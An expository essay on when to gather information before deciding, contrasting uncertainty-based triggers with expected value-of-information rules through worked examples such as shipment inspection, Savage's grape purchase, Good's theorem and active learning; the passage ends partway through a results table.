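# When to verify: expected decision value versus uncertainty as the trigger for gathering information

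## Two rules for deciding whether to check

Decision theory studies choices between actions whose results depend on facts the chooser may not know. A doctor picks a treatment without being sure of the disease, and a firm sets a price without being sure of its costs. Often the chooser can check before acting, by ordering a test, asking for a second opinion, or inspecting the goods. Checking usually takes money or time, and the result can be wrong, so the chooser must first decide whether to check.

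A chooser can use either of two broad rules to decide whether to check. Under an uncertainty trigger, the chooser checks whenever some measure of uncertainty is high. Under a value gate, the chooser checks only when they expect the result to improve their action enough to justify the check. The value gate therefore depends not just on how unsure the chooser is, but also on which actions are available, what each would gain or lose, and how far a result could shift the choice between them.

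### Actions, payoffs and signals

Suppose a buyer must accept or reject a shipment. Accepting a sound shipment brings a gain of 100, accepting a faulty one brings a loss of 300, and rejecting brings 0 either way. The buyer is unsure whether the shipment is sound and assigns a probability *p* that it is. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence.

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, sets out in full, runs as follows. For each action, multiply its payoff in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, and add up the results. Then choose the action with the highest total, its expected payoff. For the buyer, accepting has an expected payoff of

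$$100p - 300(1-p) = 400p - 300,$$

and rejecting has 0. The two are equal at *p* = 0.75. This is the action threshold: above it the buyer should accept, below it reject. The threshold comes entirely from the payoffs. Because a wrong acceptance costs three times what a right one earns, a buyer who thinks the shipment twice as likely to be sound as faulty should still send it back.

Now suppose the buyer can order an inspection before deciding. The inspection returns a signal, "pass" or "fail", and it is right 70% of the time: a sound shipment passes with probability 0.7, and a faulty one fails with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the buyer should hold after seeing the signal (the posterior) from the one held before (the prior):

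$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.7\,p}{0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p)}$$

If the prior is 0.8, 80 out of 100 shipments are sound and 20 are faulty. The inspection passes 56 of the sound ones and 6 of the faulty ones, so a pass raises the probability of soundness to 56/62, or about 0.90. It fails 24 sound shipments and 14 faulty ones, so a fail lowers the probability to 24/38, or about 0.63. Even a failed shipment is more likely sound than not, because most shipments were sound to begin with and the inspection makes many mistakes.

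The inspection also has a cost, which can include more than a fee. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first edition 1954) lists money, trouble and even human life among the possible costs of an observation, and adds that the cost can be negative, as it is for a cook who tastes the broth. He also warns that subtracting the cost from the payoff is an approximation. People do not value every unit of money equally, so the same fee can matter differently after a good result than after a bad one. Some checks also alter the thing being checked. For example, a factory that tests an electric fuse by blowing it can no longer sell that fuse. The shipment example ignores these complications and assumes that the inspection costs a fixed amount *c*, in the same units as the payoffs, and does not damage the goods.

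### What a check is worth

The value of information is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing the result of the check minus the expected payoff of choosing now. Subtracting the cost of the check gives the net value. In Savage's example, a shopper decides how many pounds of grapes to buy without knowing whether they are poor, fair or excellent. The shopper measures the result of each purchase in utiles, which are units of how much the shopper cares about the outcome.

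| Pounds bought | Poor (probability 1/4) | Fair (1/2) | Excellent (1/4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −6 | −2 | 6 | −1 |

Without further information, the best purchase is one pound, worth 1 utile. Suppose the grocer invites the shopper to taste a few grapes first. In Savage's example, the taste has five possible results, from very discouraging to very encouraging, and the shopper recalculates the expected utilities after each. The best choice is to buy nothing after the worst taste, one pound after either of the next two, two pounds after the fourth, and three pounds after the best. Averaging the expected utilities of these choices, weighted by the probability of each taste, gives 161/128 utiles, or about 1.26. The taste is therefore worth about 0.26 utile, and the shopper should give up no more utility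 than that to get it.

The two tastes that lead the shopper to buy one pound contribute nothing to the 0.26, because the shopper would have bought one pound anyway. About three quarters of the value comes from the most encouraging taste, which raises the purchase from one pound to three.

A perfect check would reveal the quality itself. The shopper would then buy no poor grapes, one pound of fair ones or three pounds of excellent ones, for an expected 2 utiles. The expected value of perfect information is thus 1 utile, and no taste or advice about their quality can be worth more.

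These values are averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by their prior probabilities, so a check with a positive value can still leave the chooser worse off in a particular case, even when its result is true. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so the person stays in. A report that it is either sunny or windy raises the expected payoff of going out to 10, and the person goes out. If it is in fact windy, the person gets 6 instead of the 8 they would have got without the report.

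The value of information also depends on attitudes to risk. For someone indifferent to risk, a gain of 200 is exactly twice as good as a gain of 100, so their utility function is linear and the value of information is an expected amount of money. For anyone else, it can be measured in more than one way, including by the expected increase in utility and by the buying price, which is the most the person should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a paper in the journal *Decision Analysis*, proves that these two measures always rank sources of information alike across different decisions only if the utility function is linear. In its example, two departments of one firm share the same aversion to risk, and at some levels of that aversion, one department's information brings the larger gain in utility while the other's has the higher buying price. The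 payoffs in the shipment example are linear, so the problem does not arise there.

### The rules as formulas

An uncertainty trigger compares one number with a cutoff:

$$\text{check if } \sigma > \tau$$

Here σ is a measure of uncertainty, such as the variance of an estimate or the entropy of a set of probabilities, and τ is a cutoff chosen in advance.

A value gate compares the net value of the check with a margin:

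$$\text{check if } V - c > \gamma, \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid s]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

Here *a* is an action, *u*(*a*) is its payoff and *s* is a signal. The first part of *V* is the payoff of the best action after each possible signal, averaged over the signals, as in Savage's calculation with the five tastes. The second part is the payoff of the best action without any signal. The margin γ is zero in the pure theory, but in practice it can be a small positive number, to avoid checks whose estimated value barely exceeds their cost.

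The gate takes much more work than the trigger. *NH-CROP* (2026) applies both to a platform that sells access to collections of text and does not know exactly what privacy and access costs each sale will bring. Before posting a price, the platform can pay for a better cost estimate. With the trigger, it compares the uncertainty of its current estimate with a cutoff. With the gate, it samples the cost figures that a check might return, finds the best price for each, averages the revenue it would expect from those prices and subtracts the fee for the check. It then compares the result with the expected revenue from the better of two prices it could post without checking. These calculations require a model of how likely a customer is to buy at each price, which the trigger does not need.

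The uncertainty trigger is appealing mostly because it is easy to use, and the paper calls checking under high uncertainty a "natural" policy. A forecaster or statistical model that produces an estimate often produces a measure of uncertainty with it, so the rule only requires comparing that measure with a cutoff. Nobody has to estimate the loss from a wrong decision, which can be the hardest figure to agree on. The same cutoff can work for many otherwise unrelated decisions, and a person can apply it without knowing how the answer will be used.

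Using uncertainty as the trigger also has some theoretical justification. A buyer who is certain that a shipment is sound gains nothing from inspecting it, because Bayes' rule leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. Some uncertainty is therefore necessary for a check to have any value. The two rules differ on whether uncertainty is also sufficient, and on whether more uncertainty makes a check more valuable.

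### From Keynes's puzzle to Howard's bidder

The idea behind the value gate grew out of a philosophical puzzle about evidence. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes asked whether someone with two equal probabilities to act on should prefer the one based on more knowledge. He found the question "highly perplexing". A probability calculated correctly from little evidence is still correct relative to that evidence, so it is not obvious why someone should gather more.

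Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who died in 1930, wrote a two-page note that apparently answers Keynes. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), the philosopher Brian Skyrms found the note, titled "Weight, or the Value of Knowledge", in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Its proof that free evidence never lowers a rational chooser's expected payoff is much like the one that made I. J. Good's 1967 paper famous.

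The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who had spent the academic year 1929–30 in Cambridge, was the first to publish an argument of this kind. *Why Do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?* (Hosiasson, 1931) describes a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures that need fine weather. The decision depends on the probability of fine weather, what the trip would bring in if the day is fine, and what it would waste if it rains.

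Hosiasson's main argument concerns a series of bets, which Torsell illustrates with a bag of coloured coins. The coins land heads half the time on average, but red ones do so 80% of the time and blue ones 30%. A bettor who sees the colour before each toss can choose a different bet for each colour. She can also bet as she would have without looking, so her expected winnings cannot be lower, and they are higher whenever some colour makes a different bet better. The argument is narrower than Good's, since it covers only repeated bets of this form and Hosiasson makes some assumptions about long-run frequencies that she does not seem to need. Pettigrew nevertheless credits her with what he considers a more important step than the theorem, which was to define the value of evidence as the value of the choice it leads to.

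Savage generalized the idea and included costs. A person who can choose among several observations, possibly including the option to observe nothing, should pick the one whose value minus expected cost is greatest. This rule is a value gate with a margin of zero. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000, a reprint of a 1961 book), then made such calculations practical for business and statistics. They developed methods for the economic analysis of sampling, which are used to decide whether the next batch of data is worth the expense of collecting it.

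Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that Claude Shannon's measure of information cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision, because it depends only on probabilities and leaves out consequences. A fair coin toss carries one bit of information in Shannon's sense whether it decides who washes the dishes or who inherits a house.

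Howard's example was a company bidding for a construction contract. The lowest bid wins, and the company knows neither the lowest rival bid nor exactly what the work will cost. The question is how much it should pay to learn one of these numbers. Suppose the company's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 million, the lowest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2 million, and the two are independent. Without either number, the company does best to bid 1.25 million, for an expected profit of about 281,000. If it learns the rival bid first, it can bid just below it whenever that would cover its expected cost, and its expected profit doubles to about 562,000. If it learns its own cost instead, its expected profit rises only to about 292,000. The range of possible rival bids is twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the rival bid is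 worth 27 times as much. Knowing its own cost would only move the company's bid to somewhere between 1 and 1.5 million, and the company still wouldn't know whether that was low enough to win.

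## Why a check that cannot change the action is worth nothing

Howard's bidder would have adjusted its bid after learning its own cost. Other checks cannot change what the chooser does, for example because the chooser has already made up their mind. These checks are worth exactly zero, no matter how unsure the chooser is or how much they would learn.

### The average payoff of a fixed action

Suppose the buyer thinks a shipment is 80% likely to be sound and will accept it whatever the inspection finds. Without an inspection, accepting has an expected payoff of 400 × 0.8 − 300 = 20. With the 70% inspection, the shipment passes with probability 0.62, and accepting it then has an expected payoff of about 61. It fails with probability 0.38, and accepting it then has an expected payoff of about −47. Weighted by their probabilities, these payoffs come to 38 and −18, which add up to 20, the same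 as without the inspection.

The good and bad news cancel because the possible posteriors always average out to the prior. Holmstrom (2003), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, gives an example with a prior of 0.5. One signal, with probability 0.6, raises it to 2/3, and the other, with probability 0.4, lowers it to 1/4, so the average is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Someone who expects a check to leave them more confident on average already has reason to be more confident. The payoff of accepting, 400*p* − 300, is a linear function of the probability *p*, so it also averages out to its value at the prior.

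The same holds for any number of states and signals. Write θ for the state of the world (here, sound or faulty). For a fixed action *a*,

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid s] = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,u(a,\theta)\sum_s P(s\mid\theta) = \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

The middle expression follows from Bayes' rule. Its inner sum equals 1, because in any given state some signal must occur.

Designers can easily overlook this identity when writing a rule for checking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that act on stored facts, such as a shipping address saved sixty days ago. It proves that a check's expected reduction in the risk of the agent's planned action is always zero. If a rule scores each check by this reduction minus the cost of checking, the score is always just minus the cost, and an agent that checked only when the score was positive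 would never check anything.

### Good's theorem

Now suppose the buyer can act on the result. The table shows the expected payoff of each action after each signal, multiplied by the probability of that signal.

| Signal | Accept | Reject | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Fail | −18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 0 | 38 |

A buyer who chooses now has to pick one column, and the better column is worth 20. A buyer who waits for the result can pick the best entry in each row, for a total of 38. The inspection is therefore worth 18.

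Picking row by row never does worse than picking a column, because the buyer could pick the same column in every row. This is the core of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Under the theorem, choosing after a free check has at least as high an expected payoff as choosing now. As Torsell recounts, Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had raised a version of Keynes's puzzle ten years earlier.

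For the general proof, let *g*(*s*, *a*) be the entry for signal *s* and action *a*, which is *P*(*s*) times the expected payoff of *a* after *s*. Then

$$\sum_s \max_a g(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_s g(s,a)$$

The left side is the expected payoff of choosing after the signal. The right side is the expected payoff of choosing now, because by the fixed-action identity each column sums to the ordinary expected payoff of its action. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two sides differ only in whether the chooser maximizes before or after summing.

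Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing a tax regime to maximize total income. It could impose one regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that produces the most income there. The second plan produces at least as much income in every state, and therefore at least as much in total. The states correspond to signals, and the regimes correspond to actions.

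The theorem does not require the signal to be reliable. In another of Ahmed and Salow's examples, someone deciding whether to bet on a horse can first listen to a free tip. The bettor doesn't have to trust the tipster, but needs some opinion about how likely the horse is to win after each forecast. If the tip is useless, the bettor can ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) builds this option into its definitions by treating a choice without information as a policy that picks the same action after every signal. An informed chooser can follow any such policy, so the value of information cannot be negative before accounting for the resources the check uses.

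A check's value is zero when one action is best in every row. It is positive if and only if at least one possible signal would make another action strictly better than the one the chooser would take now. If a failed inspection left the probability of soundness at exactly 0.75, the buyer would gain nothing by switching to rejecting, because the two actions would be tied.

The same result can be seen on a graph with the probability of soundness on the horizontal axis and the payoff of the best action on the vertical axis. The curve is flat at 0 up to the action threshold of 0.75, then rises. A straight line joins the points on the curve at the two possible posteriors, and the value of the check is the height of this line above the curve at the prior. If both posteriors are on the same side of the threshold, the line lies along the curve and the check is worth zero.

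The curve has long straight stretches because the buyer has only two actions. Skyrms describes an unpublished note in which Frank Ramsey considered a choice where the chooser sets a continuous quantity and the best setting shifts with the probability. The curve then bends everywhere, so any relevant evidence is worth something, though possibly very little. Checks that are informative but worthless therefore arise mainly in choices between a few distinct actions, such as whether to operate on a patient or convict a defendant. If Savage's shopper could have bought grapes by the gram instead of the whole pound, the two tastes that left her purchase at one pound would probably have had some value too.

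### A worthless inspection and a useful one

Suppose the buyer knows nothing about the supplier and thinks the shipment is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Accepting now has an expected payoff of −100, so the buyer should reject.

Out of 100 such shipments, the 70% inspection passes 35 sound ones and 15 faulty ones. A pass therefore raises the probability of soundness to 0.70, still below the threshold of 0.75, and a fail lowers it to 0.30. The buyer should reject the shipment either way, so the inspection is worth 0. A buyer who accepted the shipments that passed would gain 3,500 on the sound ones and lose 4,500 on the faulty ones, an average loss of 10 per shipment inspected.

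Out of every hundred shipments, an inspection that is right 90% of the time would pass 45 sound ones and 5 faulty ones. A pass would raise the probability that a shipment is sound to 0.90, so the buyer should accept it. The gain per hundred shipments is 4,500 − 1,500 = 3,000, which makes the inspection worth 30 per shipment. The buyer's initial uncertainty and payoffs are the same with either inspection, but only the more accurate one can change the decision.

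A check can also be worthless because the agent would go ahead even after a bad result. Wang and colleagues model an agent that can either act on a stored fact, with a loss if the fact is wrong, or decline to act, with a fixed loss. Suppose a stored address is 90% likely to be correct, and the agent can check it against a source that is right 90% of the time. If the source contradicts the address, the probability that the address is correct falls from 90% to 50%. The agent should still use the address if the loss from using a wrong one is less than twice the loss from declining. Checking the address could therefore be worth nothing before sending routine documents, even if the same check would be worthwhile before sending something valuable.

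### How often the action changes, and how much the change gains

The fixed-action identity also gives a useful way to break down the value of a check. Let *a*₀ be the action the chooser would take now. Its expected payoff now equals its average payoff over the possible signals, so the value of the check is the average, over signals, of how much better the best action is than *a*₀. Signals that leave *a*₀ the best action contribute zero. What remains is

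$$V = P(\text{switch}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{gain} \mid \text{switch}]$$

The table applies this to the shipment. The last row adds a buyer who is 87% sure that the shipment is sound.

| Prior | Inspection is right | Best action now | Probability of a switch | Average gain from a switch | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | Reject | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.50 | 90% | Reject | 0.50 | 60 | 30 |
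| 0.80 | 70% | Accept | 0.38 | 47.4 | 18 |
| 0.87 | 70% | Accept | 0.35 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

A switch can have a high average gain even if it is usually a mistake. With a prior of 0.80, the inspection fails 38 shipments out of 100, and 24 of those are sound. A buyer who rejects all 38 gives up 2,400 on the sound ones but avoids losing 4,200 on the 14 faulty ones, for a net gain of 1,800, or 18 per shipment inspected.

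With a prior of 0.87, the inspection changes the buyer's action almost as often, but it is worth only 1.2. A fail lowers the probability of soundness to about 0.74, just below the threshold, where rejecting is barely better than accepting. If the inspection cost 5, it would be worth buying at 0.80 but not at 0.87. A check has value only if it can change the action, but even then it may be worth less than it costs.

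This matters for any rule based only on how likely a check is to change the decision. *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Felli and Hazen, 1998) criticizes measures used in medical decision-making for considering only that likelihood and ignoring how much the payoff would change. These measures come from sensitivity analysis, which examines how far a recommendation depends on uncertain inputs. A follow-up, *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999), argues that the right question is "How likely and with what effect?" The expected value of perfect information covers both, since it is the probability that the decision changes times the average payoff the chooser would otherwise forgo.

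Felli and Hazen use the example of an earlier study of treatments for pyriform sinus cancer, a cancer of the throat. The best plan was surgery followed by radiation, with an expected benefit of 108 quality-adjusted weeks of life. The original analysts judged five uncertain quantities important, based on how close each was to the point where another treatment would become better. Felli and Hazen estimated that knowing any one of the five exactly would add less than 1.3 weeks to the expected benefit. The most valuable single quantity to learn was not among the five. It was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation. Knowing all the quantities they treated as uncertain would add about 6 weeks. These estimates depend on probability distributions that Felli and Hazen fitted to the ranges in the original study, and on their assumption that the quantities were independent.

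### Does a check at least lower the risk?

Someone might object that a check that changes nothing is still worth having because it makes the action safer. For example, a buyer who is 90% sure a shipment is sound may want to inspect it before accepting it, to reduce the risk of a bad purchase.

Out of 100 such shipments, 90 are sound and 10 are faulty. The 70% inspection passes 66, of which 3 are faulty, and fails 34, of which 7 are faulty. A shipment is about 95% likely to be sound after a pass and about 79% likely after a fail. Both figures are above the threshold, so the buyer should accept the shipment either way. The buyer therefore accepts all 100 and gets 10 faulty ones, the same number as without the inspections.

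The inspections only tell the buyer which shipments are more likely to be faulty, which prevents no losses if the buyer accepts them all anyway. The estimated risk falls after a pass and rises after a fail, and the two changes cancel on average. Inspection can seem to reduce risk because it is natural to imagine a pass. It does reduce the buyer's uncertainty by at least one common measure, since the variance of the belief, *p*(1 − *p*), falls from 0.090 to an average of 0.084. A rule that rewarded reductions in variance would count this as a benefit, even though the inspection saves the buyer no money.

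People who make this objection often have other actions in mind. If the goods fail inspection, the buyer might ask for a discount or test each item before using it. These options belong in the list of actions, and the inspection may well have a positive value once they are included. An inspector who repairs the faults they find does lower the risk, but by changing the goods.

People can also check for reasons unrelated to choosing a better action. Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades*, model people who decide in turn whether to act as if a claim is true. Before acting, each can pay for an investigation that may prove the claim but cannot disprove it. The first to find proof gets a reward, such as a prize or a better reputation.

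Suppose an investigation finds proof half the time when a claim is true. Investigating raises the chance of acting correctly from 60% to 70% for someone who thinks the claim is 60% likely to be true. If they instead think it is 70% likely, a failed investigation lowers the probability only to about 54%, so they act as if the claim is true whatever the investigation finds, and their chance of acting correctly stays at 70%. They may still investigate because they have a 35% chance of winning the reward for finding proof. That reward counts as a negative cost of checking, like the pleasure Savage's cook takes in tasting the broth, and not as part of the value of information.

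### What the theorem assumes

Good's proof is short partly because it takes a good deal for granted. Skyrms makes several of the assumptions explicit, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes cases in which the theorem fails. The main assumptions are:

- The check is free. If it isn't, the theorem still holds for the value of information, but not for the net value.
- The chooser has a single probability for each state and each signal, and ranks actions by expected payoff. The probabilities of the states do not depend on which action the chooser takes or on whether they check.
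- Checking does not change the payoffs of the actions, and every action available before the check is still available after it. Skyrms's example of a violation is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is.
- The possible results do not overlap and cover every case, so that exactly one of them occurs, and the chooser learns which.
- After the check, the chooser will update by Bayes' rule and take the best action, and is certain of this beforehand. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst action available, and who would do better not to look.

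## Why the most uncertain case is often not the one to check

To use an uncertainty trigger, the chooser needs a number for how unsure they are. Variance and entropy are two common choices. The variance of an unknown quantity is the average squared distance between its possible values and their mean. For a yes-or-no fact with probability *p*, counted as 1 or 0, it equals *p*(1 − *p*). Entropy comes from Shannon's theory of communication. In bits, it is

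$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

*On the Structure of Information* (Gottwald and Braun, 2024) describes the original idea behind entropy, which was the length of the message needed to report a result. Suppose a test has four possible results with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A sender can report the most likely as 0, the next as 10, and the other two as 110 and 111. The average message is then 1.75 binary digits long, which equals the entropy, and no binary code has a shorter average.

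Both measures are zero for someone who is certain, and for a yes-or-no fact both are highest at a probability of 0.5. Someone who can check only some cases can rank them by either measure and start with the most uncertain, instead of using a cutoff. A buyer with a hundred shipments would start with those whose chance of being sound is closest to 50%.

### The decision behind each measure

*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) calls a measure of uncertainty valid if, in some decision problem, it equals the expected loss from not knowing the state of the world. This loss is the expected value of perfect information for that problem.

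A measure of uncertainty is valid if and only if it is zero at certainty and concave. Concavity means that the uncertainty of an average of several beliefs is at least the average of their uncertainties. Since posteriors average to the prior, no check can raise uncertainty on average.

Variance and entropy both pass this test. For variance, the decision is to guess an unknown quantity, and the loss is the square of the error. If the quantity is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the best guess is 4, and the expected loss is 4, which is also the variance. Someone who knew the quantity would lose nothing, so the value of perfect information equals the variance.

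Entropy corresponds to a decision in which a forecaster announces a probability for each possible outcome and receives the logarithm of the probability given to the one that occurs. The forecaster does best by announcing their true beliefs, and their expected loss is then the entropy. Frankel and Kamenica credit this result to a 1956 paper by John Kelly. The decision is unusual because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an outcome that then occurs suffers an infinite loss. Frankel and Kamenica point out that no decision problem with finite payoffs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty.

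An entropy trigger is therefore already a rule about the value of information. It prompts a check whenever perfect information would be worth more than the cutoff to a forecaster paid by the logarithmic score. The buyer of a shipment has different payoffs from that forecaster, and the inspection provides imperfect information.

### What ignorance costs the buyer

For a choice between two actions, Frankel and Kamenica work out the value of a single piece of news after it arrives. Let *q* be the probability before the news, *p* the probability after it, and *r* the action threshold. They scale the payoffs so that the advantage of the second action over the first, at probability *p*, is *p* − *r*. Leaving aside the case where the chooser starts exactly at the threshold, the news is worth

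$$v_r(p,q) = \begin{cases} |p-r| & \text{if } r \text{ lies between } p \text{ and } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When new information leads someone to switch actions, they gain the difference between the two actions' expected values under the new belief. The old belief affects this gain only by determining which action they would have taken otherwise.

In their example the threshold is 0.5. News that moves the belief from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4, while news that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing. The two are almost equally informative by any smooth measure, including the change in entropy.

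The expected loss from not knowing the state is a triangular function of the current belief:

$$C_r(q) = \begin{cases} q(1-r) & \text{if } q \le r \\ (1-q)\,r & \text{if } q > r \end{cases}$$

Setting *r* = 0.75 and multiplying by 400 converts this to the shipment's payoffs. Below the threshold, the buyer rejects and gives up 100 if the shipment is sound, so the expected loss from not knowing is 100*q*. Above it, the buyer accepts and loses 300 if the shipment is faulty, so the expected loss is 300(1 − *q*). The loss peaks at 75 when *q* = 0.75. Perfect information is therefore worth most to a buyer at the action threshold, where the entropy is 0.81 bits, even though entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when *q* = 0.5.

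The table compares the two shipments from the previous section, each with the 70% inspection.

| Prior | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Cost of ignorance | Bits gained by inspecting | Value of inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 60 | 0.077 | 18 |

If the inspection costs 5, the buyer should inspect only the shipment at 0.80. No cutoff on entropy or variance selects that shipment alone, because any cutoff low enough to include it also includes the one at 0.50. Ranking the shipments by how many bits the inspection is expected to yield also fails, because the worthless inspection at 0.50 is expected to yield about 50% more bits than the useful one at 0.80.

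The triangular function gives the correct value in both cases. At 0.80, ignorance costs the buyer 60. That cost becomes about 29 after a pass and about 63 after a fail, for an average of 42. The average reduction is 18, which is exactly what the inspection is worth. At 0.50, a pass raises the cost from 50 to 70 and a fail lowers it to 30, so the average stays at 50 and the inspection is worth nothing. A pass lowers this buyer's uncertainty as measured by entropy, but it makes perfect information worth more to them because it brings them closer to changing their mind.

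Frankel and Kamenica prove that this match is general. If a measure of information and a measure of uncertainty come from the same decision problem, the expected amount of information from any check equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If they come from different problems, these two quantities need not be equal. We can therefore describe a value gate as a rule about reducing uncertainty, provided that the buyer measures uncertainty by how much they expect to lose by deciding without knowing the truth.

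Some plausible measures of information do not correspond to any decision. One is how far a check moves the buyer's probability. Starting from 0.5, a perfect inspection always moves the probability by 0.5. A 70% inspection followed by a perfect one moves it first by 0.2 and then by an average of 0.42, for a total of 0.62. The buyer ends up knowing the same thing either way, but the two-step route gets a higher score. A seller paid by this score could earn more by releasing the same information in two pieces.

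### Which thresholds an entropy trigger suits

For a yes-or-no fact, Frankel and Kamenica also show that every decision problem is equivalent to a mixture of two-action problems with different thresholds. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 get equal weight, the mixture gives half the variance:

$$\int_0^1 C_r(q)\,dr = \frac{q(1-q)}{2}$$

Variance is therefore a sensible measure for someone who may face any threshold and has no reason to expect one more than another. A weather service that publishes forecasts for farmers, airlines and wedding planners is roughly in this position if those users have similar stakes.

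Getting entropy instead requires weighting each threshold *r* by 1/(*r*(1 − *r*)), which counts a threshold of 0.01 or 0.99 about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. Entropy therefore suits someone who mostly faces decisions that require near certainty one way or the other. Few people choose it for this reason. A buyer who knows that the threshold is 0.75 has no need to average over thresholds, and an entropy trigger would optimize for a mixture of decisions that this buyer does not face.

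### When uncertainty is a good guide

Uncertainty still matters, because a check has no value without it. No check is worth more than perfect information, so a buyer who is 99% sure that a shipment is sound should never pay more than 3 to inspect it. If uncertainty is low enough, a buyer who roughly knows the stakes can therefore rule out a check without further calculation.

In some problems the two rules agree completely. Suppose accepting a faulty shipment costs 100 instead of 300, so that both kinds of mistake cost 100 and the action threshold is 0.5. The 70% inspection is then worth

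$$100 \times \big(0.7 - \max(p,\,1-p)\big)$$

for any prior between 0.3 and 0.7, and nothing outside that range. Its value is highest at 0.5 and falls equally on both sides, just as entropy does. If the inspection costs 5, a value gate tells the buyer to inspect between 0.35 and 0.65, and an entropy trigger with a cutoff of about 0.934 bits selects exactly the same shipments. But if the fee rises to 15, the right cutoff becomes 0.993 bits. To find it, the buyer needs the same payoffs, accuracy and cost as for the gate, although they only have to do the calculation once if these stay fixed.

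Estimation problems can also favour the trigger. Take someone who must estimate several quantities and loses the square of each error. If their belief about a quantity follows a normal distribution with variance σ², and an instrument adds independent normal error with variance ν², one measurement lowers the expected loss by

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

This rises with σ². With the same instrument, fee and penalty for error throughout, the most uncertain quantity is the best one to measure.

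### Uncertainty that a check cannot remove

The estimation example assumes that measurement can reduce all of the uncertainty, but often some of it is due to chance. Researchers in machine learning call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty from randomness in the outcome aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% but be very unsure of that figure because she has little data.

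For example, suppose the organizer of an outdoor event can rent a tent for 30, and rain without a tent would cost 100. The organizer should rent the tent if the chance of rain is above 30%. In one town, long records show a 50% chance of rain, and no information available before the event would change that estimate. The organizer should rent the tent, and checking the records again is worth nothing.

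In another town, the chance of rain is 40% if a weather front is on its way and zero if it isn't. The organizer thinks these are equally likely, so the overall chance of rain is 20%. Without checking, the organizer should skip the tent, at an expected cost of 20. If they look up the front first, they can rent the tent only when the front is coming, which lowers the expected cost to 15. The lookup is worth the difference, 5.

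Rain has an entropy of 1 bit in the first town and 0.72 bits in the second. A trigger based on entropy would favour checking in the first town, where the check is useless. In the second, the check removes about 0.24 bits on average, leaving 0.49 bits of uncertainty when the organizer has to decide.

The distinction between ignorance and randomness matters for deciding whether to check. But an organizer who has no time to check needs only the overall chance of rain to decide what to do.

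The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less fixed than their names suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that how much uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss function, how the chooser learns from data, and which data they can collect. Next week's rain may be pure chance to someone with only historical records but partly predictable to someone with satellite images. The useful figure for deciding on a particular check is how much that check would reduce uncertainty, not how much unlimited data could.

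### Choosing data for a model or for a decision

Active learning, a branch of machine learning, deals with the same problem on a larger scale. A system learns to make predictions from labelled examples, and each label costs money because it requires an expert or an experiment, so the system or its designer must choose which examples to label next. A popular method, uncertainty sampling, is to label the examples whose predictions are most uncertain.

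Checking the most uncertain case is not always the best method, even when the only goal is accurate prediction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* compares choosing examples to label by the entropy of a model's predictions with choosing them by BALD, a score that estimates how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Choosing by BALD led to better predictions. An example whose label is mostly noise can have high entropy, but the model learns little from its label.

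The best labels to acquire also depend on which errors matter. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that the standard methods based on information and variance suit only two measures of error, logarithmic and squared. They derive rules for choosing labels that suit other measures. In one experiment, a model learned a curve from 3 initial points and 25 more that it acquired one at a time. One rule chose points to reduce the variance of the predictions, and another did the same but gave more weight to places where the curve was high. The table shows the average error over 25 runs.

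| Rule for choosing points | Squared error | Squared error with high values weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 343 |
| Reduce variance | 0.34 | 107 |
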